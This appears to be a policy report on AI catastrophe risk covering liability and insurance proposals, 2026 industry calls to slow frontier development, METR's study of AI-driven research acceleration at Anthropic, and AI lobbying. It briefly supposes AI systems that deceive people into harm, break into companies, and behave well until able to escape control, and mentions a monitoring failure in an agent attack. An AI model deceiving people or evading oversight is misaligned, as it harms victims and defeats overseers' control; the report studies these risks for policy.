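He imagines an AI system that tricks 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk had an expected cost of

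0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

The company would therefore pay each victim another $20 million. Only the company responsible pays these damages, so they do not cancel out between rivals the way the shared loss does in Tan's race model.

The award may need to be even larger. If only one in ten such systems causes a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit, a developer facing a $2 billion award would pay only $200 million on average for taking a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk, and few companies could pay that.

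Existing law is a serious obstacle because American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. In 2008 the Supreme Court, applying maritime law, cut the award to about $500 million, roughly equal to the compensation. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change the rules for AI.

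Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If the Hugging Face attack had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a trillion-dollar disaster, the punitive damages would be $100 million. If the chance was one in 1,000, they would be $1 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which estimate is right. Weil replies that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict their rules should be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

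The objection he takes most seriously is that some catastrophes may arrive without a near miss. A developer that expects no small accidents will not expect to pay for them, however dangerous its system is. Companies might also find cheap ways to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent large ones. The scheme would fail entirely if an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control.

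Heavy damages could also discourage honesty. Anthropic told two organisations about break-ins they had not noticed. If each disclosure might have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, it would have had a strong reason not to look for break-ins.

Weil responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments write proper safety rules. They worry that strict liability could discourage useful innovation. Weil answers that governments can subsidise useful research directly, without letting companies pass their risks on to others.

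### Insurers as inspectors

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Developers would then pay for the risk before any accident. Suppose a developer must insure against a disaster that would cost the insurer $50 billion, and the insurer puts the yearly chance at 0.2%. The premium has to be at least $100 million a year. If the developer convinces the insurer that it has halved the risk, it saves $50 million a year.

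But insurance can also make a company careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Cristian Trout, who wrote it, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, refuse to cover it, make it pay part of each loss and fund safety research. They can also do harm by underpricing their policies to win customers or by encouraging companies to hide information that might be used against them in court.

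Trout concludes that insurance does the most good where a company's other incentives for safety are weakest. It adds little for small accidents that hurt customers, because customers already demand safer products, as they do in Tsoy's model. It could add much more for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. AI developers may be overconfident, unable to pay for a disaster, or too focused on competing for market share. They also tend to underinvest in safety research, because their rivals benefit from it too.

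He does not expect the market to solve this on its own, because insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. He wants governments to require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. If one developer's accident raised everyone's premiums, they would all have a reason to watch one another. He would not allow a company to use an insurer that it alone owned, because the company would still bear its own risk.

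Since 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have covered losses from ordinary AI failures, such as mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools. Other insurers are withdrawing cover, and new standard wording, available since January 2026, lets American insurers exclude harm from generative AI from general business policies. According to Clyde & Co, insurers still have to decide whether to treat a break-in by an AI agent like an ordinary cyberattack.

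### Lessons from reactors and oil rigs

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required US nuclear plant operators to insure themselves up to a limit and capped their liability at that limit. Today the operator of a damaged plant draws first on $500 million of private insurance. The owners of all the country's reactors then contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. An accident at one plant can therefore cost every other operator money. Trout's jointly owned insurer would give AI developers a similar interest in one another's safety.

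Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI because it caps liability and leaves the public to bear any loss above the cap. He considers this more tolerable for nuclear power, since engineers know how to run reactors safely and regulators can make them do so.

Removing the cap does not solve the problem if the company is too small to pay. Japan put no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but required only 120 billion yen of cover for each plant. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times that amount. The government provided the money and took control of the operator, which is supposed to repay the money over decades.

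Who pays for an oil spill depends heavily on the size of the company responsible. Under a 1990 US law, the company responsible for a spill from an offshore rig had to pay for the clean-up, but its liability for other damage was normally capped at $75 million. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, BP waived the cap and eventually paid about $65 billion. It could afford to because it was one of the largest oil companies in the world. A small driller would have gone bankrupt and left most of the cost to other people.

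### Which harms reach the developer

Liability works best when the victim knows about the harm, can trace it to a company and wants to sue, and when the company can pay. Many harms from AI fail at least one of these conditions.

| Harm | Can liability make the developer pay? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a company | Often | The victim may not notice or may not want to sue |
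| A chatbot gives harmful advice | Sometimes | The developer can blame the business that used it or the customer |
| A criminal uses AI for fraud | Sometimes | The criminal's own choice comes between the developer and the harm |
| AI replaces workers | Rarely | Replacing workers is not usually a legal wrong |
| AI spreads political disinformation | Rarely | Few people can prove a personal loss |
| A disaster costs trillions of dollars | In part | The developer runs out of money |
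| Humanity becomes extinct | No | Nobody is left to sue |

A developer can also make a disaster more likely without owing anyone damages. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model that Chinese laboratories learn from, and OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. OpenAI might have to pay for the damage, but no court would hold Meta responsible for speeding up the race.

A victim in one country may also be unable to collect from a developer in another, and Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to enforce each other's court judgments. Lawsuits would be less effective if governments took over the laboratories, since governments can often refuse to be sued.

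## The 2026 calls to slow down

Courts and insurers probably cannot make AI developers pay for the worst disasters, so much depends on whether developers restrain themselves. Between July and November 2026, leaders and employees of rival companies publicly called for AI development to slow down. Their companies kept building new models during those months, so we can compare these public statements with the companies' actions.

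### The first appeals

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought AI might soon take over AI research, and feared that its capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field down. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

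The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They gave up little by signing, because they asked for the means to slow down later and did not ask their employers to slow down now. But they showed one another that people at several competing companies had the same fear. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing. Knowing that others share the fear can help firms trust one another in an assurance game.

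Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body. According to The Indian Express, it would develop ways to assess frontier models and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests. The body could set the same minimum standard for every developer, but testing alone does not limit how fast they work.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards. Yet his reasoning about OpenAI's own research was that of a firm in a prisoner's dilemma. He explained that OpenAI was steering its research towards AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he did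 not think that greatly speeding up AI research was the right choice for the field as a whole.

### Amodei's three steps

Six days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted developers to increase AI's capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting development.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every developer to act as if the attack had been its own.

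Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying it.

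Anthropic therefore promised to take only one step on its own, and that step does not slow AI development. It still matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slower pace more easily when they detect cheating quickly.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also argued that companies could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage, and that the United States could keep its lead. A selfish company that believed in the danger could support such a plan, since it would become safer without falling behind its competitors.

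Several of his competitors replied within two days, as The Indian Express reported.

| Who replied | What he supported | What he added or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need for a slower pace, and embedded evaluators at OpenAI too | Saw no need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before starting |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Amodei's argument in general | Made no specific promise |
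| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the plan | Thought the details needed work, and pointed to his standards body |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Independent auditors, and ways to make the slowdown "more than just talk" | Wanted room for open models and no control by a handful of companies |

None of the four named a speed limit that his own company would follow. Altman made the clearest new commitment, which was about inspection.

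### The proposals of November

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement, and it would block training or release if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

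Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. Each new model helps researchers build the next one faster, and the wait would interrupt this cycle. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

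thezvi supported the risk assessments but doubted that a law could make a careless company take them seriously. He pointed out that Anthropic already has one document that it wrote to satisfy California's law and another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it treats as its real policy. A company that wanted to evade the law could write a convincing report and change nothing.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI could surpass people, even if researchers learned to align it perfectly. The limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, under shared standards that would not disadvantage more cautious companies. They did not explain who would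 enforce the standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

### Setting a limit by prediction

An agreement to slow down needs a way to tell how advanced each company's AI is. Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

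A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Suppose it assigns the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually appear. Its log-perplexity is then

−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero. The table converts OpenAI's scores this way, on the assumption that the company uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

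| Log-perplexity | Equivalent chance given to each correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a more recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Small improvements in prediction can therefore bring large and unexpected new abilities. Pachocki thinks AI itself could produce a rapid series of advances in training methods as early as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up. He wants developers to agree not to go beyond a set score until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

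PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist did not set the first limit or a date for it. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Pachocki acknowledges several problems with the measure. Companies test their models on different texts, and OpenAI's own figures come from its private computer code. No predictor can guess every word, so the score has a lower limit, but nobody knows what it is. Perplexity also misses improvements made after a model's initial training (pretraining). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2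 was far more capable, mostly because OpenAI had taught its models to reason. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, so Pachocki's plan depends on the "other measurements" he wants to use alongside it.

Still, publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because it gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the AI chief at rival Microsoft, soon supported the effort and announced that a Microsoft model had scored 0.819 on the same test data.

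### What the companies gave up

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work when Amodei's first essay appeared. It paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, then released the model to a limited group of users while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

OpenAI had its own strong reason to stop, because it had to fix the monitoring that failed during the Hugging Face attack. A company that repairs its systems after an accident may be acting responsibly, but we can't tell from that whether it would slow down without one. OpenAI then released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

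In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model from that month until January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. He promised a longer delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

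Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October, in the filing for its share sale. At the time, the company described a delay of more than a month to protect the model from theft. Outsiders cannot check the original schedule, but a false statement in such a filing could bring legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

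Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases did not break any promise, because Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a halt. But customers and competitors saw little sign of a slowdown.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model understates the effect slightly. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the run that starts in January can use those improvements.

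Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. The promise exempts work on safety and security. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects this wait to achieve more than the six-week delay if Anthropic maintains it while AI takes over AI research, because it would apply to every new model. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, and Lifland estimated the effect of that too.

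| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements to a model, so its real effect could be smaller.

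If he is roughly right about the six-week delay, it did not improve safety much. Anthropic may still have lost customers, because a product that arrives six weeks late can lose sales even if the company's research has barely slowed. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is willing to risk sales for safety than that the delay made the world safer.

Both companies also let in embedded evaluators but did not give them the full access promised. Outsiders therefore depend on each company to decide which secrets the evaluators may see.

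### How fast Anthropic was moving

Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Amodei published his first essay during that time. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work of a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its AI for the work.

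The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Their main evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

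METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight, because they had been given quickly and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

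The estimate of a doubling could easily be wrong. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons why METR might have overestimated the acceleration: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to this in the next 12 months, but was not confident in that judgement.

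Readers cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He thought that revealing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster, and he acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Anthropic would have reason to withhold the evidence whether it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers or to protect its commercial interests, so readers cannot tell from the decision which mattered more to the company.

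Anthropic's earlier public reports had made the acceleration look slower. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) found in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The numbers are close, but the public version left out Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the factor had already reached two.

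Anthropic also kept training more powerful models after Amodei's appeal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last of them in September or October. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, it would still have made about 1.8 years of progress at its old speed if it had worked twice as fast for the rest of the year.

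thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic already seems to have crossed the acceleration threshold at which its safety policy can require a delay. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own assessment. But the policy requires no delay when a careless competitor is close behind, so crossing the threshold might change little.

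### Why companies might ask for a slowdown

Perhaps the developers are sincere but cannot escape the race. Pachocki's essay supports this explanation, since he admitted that OpenAI was pursuing research he would not want everyone to speed up. The employees described the same pressure in July. The companies asked for common rules, made small sacrifices alone and kept working on the next model, as people would if they feared a disaster but expected their rivals to carry on.

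David Sacks believes the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), but thought Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. In September 2026 Sacks compared the companies' demand for regulation to blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination a cartel.

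Gomez has an obvious interest in the question, but regulation does often favour large companies. A $50 million bill for auditors and evaluators would take 0.1% of yearly revenue from a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but half from one with revenue of $100 million.

The waiting period fits this explanation less well. It would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, so it would mainly hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. A leader that wanted to protect its position would have little reason to propose it, unless it expected the auditing rules to hurt its rivals more.

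But the leaders could also profit from slowing down together. Suppose three companies must each spend $10 billion on a new model this year just to keep their customers. If all three wait a year, each keeps its customers and postpones the expense, while the customers go without a better product. An agreement to slow down would therefore look the same whether the companies were acting as a cartel or were afraid of their own technology.

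Publicity may also have played a part. Amodei published his first essay about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading and his second eleven days after. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, adding roughly $3.5 billion to the value of Amodei's holding. Tech Trenches notes that some funds had to buy shares that day because a major stock index was adding the company, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay. But investors clearly did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

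The wish to sell shares cannot fully explain the calls to slow down. The July statement had signatories at Google DeepMind and Meta, and both Google and Meta had gone public years earlier. Amodei had also warned about AI long before he had a company to sell. The METR study embarrassed a chief executive who had just called for restraint, but investors may have liked the news that his company was improving its models twice as fast.

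Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, accused the AI labs of stressing security problems to sell security products. Nvidia sells the chips that faster AI development requires, so both sides have money at stake.

Lifland objects that the slowdown is too small. He thinks researchers need many years to learn to align superintelligent AI, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei, by contrast, seems to believe that a moderate slowdown and careful engineering could make the risks very small. If Lifland is right, Amodei could be completely sincere and still do far too little.

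### What would separate the explanations

Anthropic's behaviour in January will provide some evidence. If a rival releases a better model and Anthropic still extends its delay because a safety problem remains, neither publicity nor profit would easily explain the decision. Starting on time would be harder to interpret, since the work might have gone well. Embedded evaluators could confirm when training began and what the company had fixed.

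How a company uses the extra time would also be informative. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research computing power well above July's 6% during the delay, that would suggest it meant to spend the time as Amodei promised. Lifland's doubts about the delay would look stronger if the share stayed the same and the rest went into making the next model more capable.

American competition law offers another test. It forbids competitors to restrict trade by agreement, and good intentions are not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that privately agreed to release models more slowly could therefore face prosecution or lawsuits. But the law allows companies to slow down individually and to ask Congress for a rule that binds them all.

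Amodei wants governments to remove the legal obstacles to coordination, while Altman does not think companies need to wait for that. They may both be right, because companies can admit evaluators and publish their scores without an agreement, but jointly limiting the speed of development carries more legal risk. Altman's answer makes competition law a weaker excuse for delaying steps a company can take alone.

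Congress could test the companies' motives with a narrow exemption from competition law. The exemption could let developers agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, under government supervision, while still forbidding agreements on prices or customers. Smaller companies could have a say in the rules. Developers who mainly feared a disaster should welcome these conditions, while those who wanted a cartel would probably resist them. If the companies still could not agree on a limit after receiving the exemption, that would show that competition law had not been the main obstacle.

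## Company money in AI law and elections

Congress has not offered AI developers an exemption from competition law, but several state legislatures have proposed safety rules that would bind all the large developers. If a company wants to be more careful and is held back only by the fear that rivals would overtake it, it should welcome such a rule, so a company that fights one must have some reason other than that fear.

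In the race between two firms that would each lose 40 in a disaster, each firm expects 30.2 if both race and 48.2 if both hold back, so a law that made both hold back would be worth 18 to each. A firm that thinks disaster is only a tenth as likely expects 48.0 from racing and 49.8 under the law, so the law is worth only 1.8 to it. If obeying the law reduced each firm's payoff by 5, the more worried firm would support it and the less worried firm would oppose it. A worried firm with an 80% chance of winning might also oppose a law that erased its lead, because it expects 53.6 from the race, more than the 48.2 it expects if both hold back.

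A company may have more innocent reasons to oppose a bill. The bill may require paperwork that makes nobody safer, add to a confusing mix of fifty different state laws, or ruin small companies with costs that large ones can easily afford. One way to check these reasons is to see whether the company still opposes the bill once legislators fix the problem.

A company can also support a law at little risk to itself if the law is unlikely to pass. In 2021 activists secretly filmed an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that backing a carbon tax gave the company a talking point and that he did not expect one to pass.

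### California's first attempt

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 1047. It covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving to Texas.

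California's vetoed AI safety bill would have required developers to write a plan for preventing catastrophes and to be able to turn off the models they controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the state's attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The original bill would also have created a new agency and let the state seek large penalties before any harm had occurred.

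In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support the bill only if they changed it. It wanted some kind of law because, it wrote, private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But researchers did not yet know which precautions worked, and Anthropic feared that the state would enforce the wrong ones. It asked legislators to drop the new agency and let each developer write its own safety plan. Under its proposal, the state could act before a disaster only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, a developer with a poor plan could share the liability.

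Anthropic's version would have relied mostly on the threat of lawsuits, which is weakest for the largest disasters.

Legislators adopted many of the changes, dropping the agency and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm. They kept compulsory audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic viewed the bill more favorably as the draft improved, as a company with honest objections would, but the changes had also made the bill easier to comply with.

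Other developers remained opposed. ThePrint reports that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters expressing concern, and that Meta thought the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fought the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, calling its requirements premature in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, said that California should probably pass the bill, and more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

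OpenAI's preference for a federal law is less persuasive because Congress was not close to passing one. In the same week, Anthropic told Newsom that it did not expect Congress to act in time, and more than two years later Congress still has not passed such a law.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. These objections were nearly the opposite of the industry's complaint, made by the Chamber of Commerce, that the bill would stifle innovation. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message does not show how much the lobbying influenced him, though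 he mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state.

### The laws that passed

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main requirements of these two laws.

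| Law | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
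| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, although it would have preferred a federal law. The bill resembled the one Anthropic had asked for in 2024 and included the same 15-day deadline, but it did not make developers share liability for a catastrophe. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked California to exempt companies that had signed a comparable federal or European agreement. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

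New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic took no official position on this version, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* describes fierce opposition from the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

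AI companies became more supportive of the laws as the laws became cheaper to obey. SB 53 has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in every ten minutes or so. The largest developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the laws mostly kept them from breaking that promise. A company's support for such a law is weak evidence that it would accept one that delayed its products.

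Anthropic has since asked for a law that would let the government block AI models that fail safety tests, a power it had not wanted California to have in 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass all three state laws, but that disclosure is no longer enough. He wants rules like those for aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

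Amodei's explanation is that nobody knew in 2024 what form the risks would take, and that Claude Mythos Preview has since shown how well AI can break into computer systems. A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic is now much richer and can afford testing that its smaller rivals cannot. But the rule would apply to Anthropic's most valuable products, and the company would lose a great deal if one of them failed. Amodei's November principles go further and would also limit the speed of AI self-improvement.

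### One national rule or none

A federal law can override state laws, a power lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to a defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

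The industry supports pre-emption, arguing that developers cannot easily follow many different sets of rules. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the industry-funded group Leading the Future, favours a single national framework that protects people while encouraging innovation (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

The 2025 ban would have removed state safety rules without putting any federal safety standard in their place. Consistency would be a good reason to replace state safety laws with a federal one, but a company that only wanted consistent rules would have had no reason to accept the ban. Amodei publicly opposed it and proposed a national disclosure standard instead.

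The laws that passed have also weakened the argument. New York and Illinois largely copied California's law, so a developer can use much of the same paperwork in all three states. It can easily handle the main differences, such as the reporting deadline, by following the strictest rule.

Federal pre-emption became much less likely when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* explains that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. It also warns that a new safety law could still fail, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them.

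### The committees and their donors

American companies and individuals can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, political committees that spend on elections without coordinating with candidates. Three sets of committees entered the 2026 elections mainly because of AI.

| Group | Aim | Main known donors | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national standard | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife ($25 million) | Spent at least $54 million |
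| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections), Dario Amodei ($1 million) | Spent more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Meta's committees | Candidates friendly to AI, mostly in state races | Meta | Prepared to spend $65 million |

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the organisation copied a cryptocurrency group, which had raised a huge fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who did not. The threat can work even on politicians whom such a group never attacks, since they may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target.

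Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First to oppose it. The network's non-profit arm said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) restricted its gifts to public education and policy work. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for advertisements about AI policy and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

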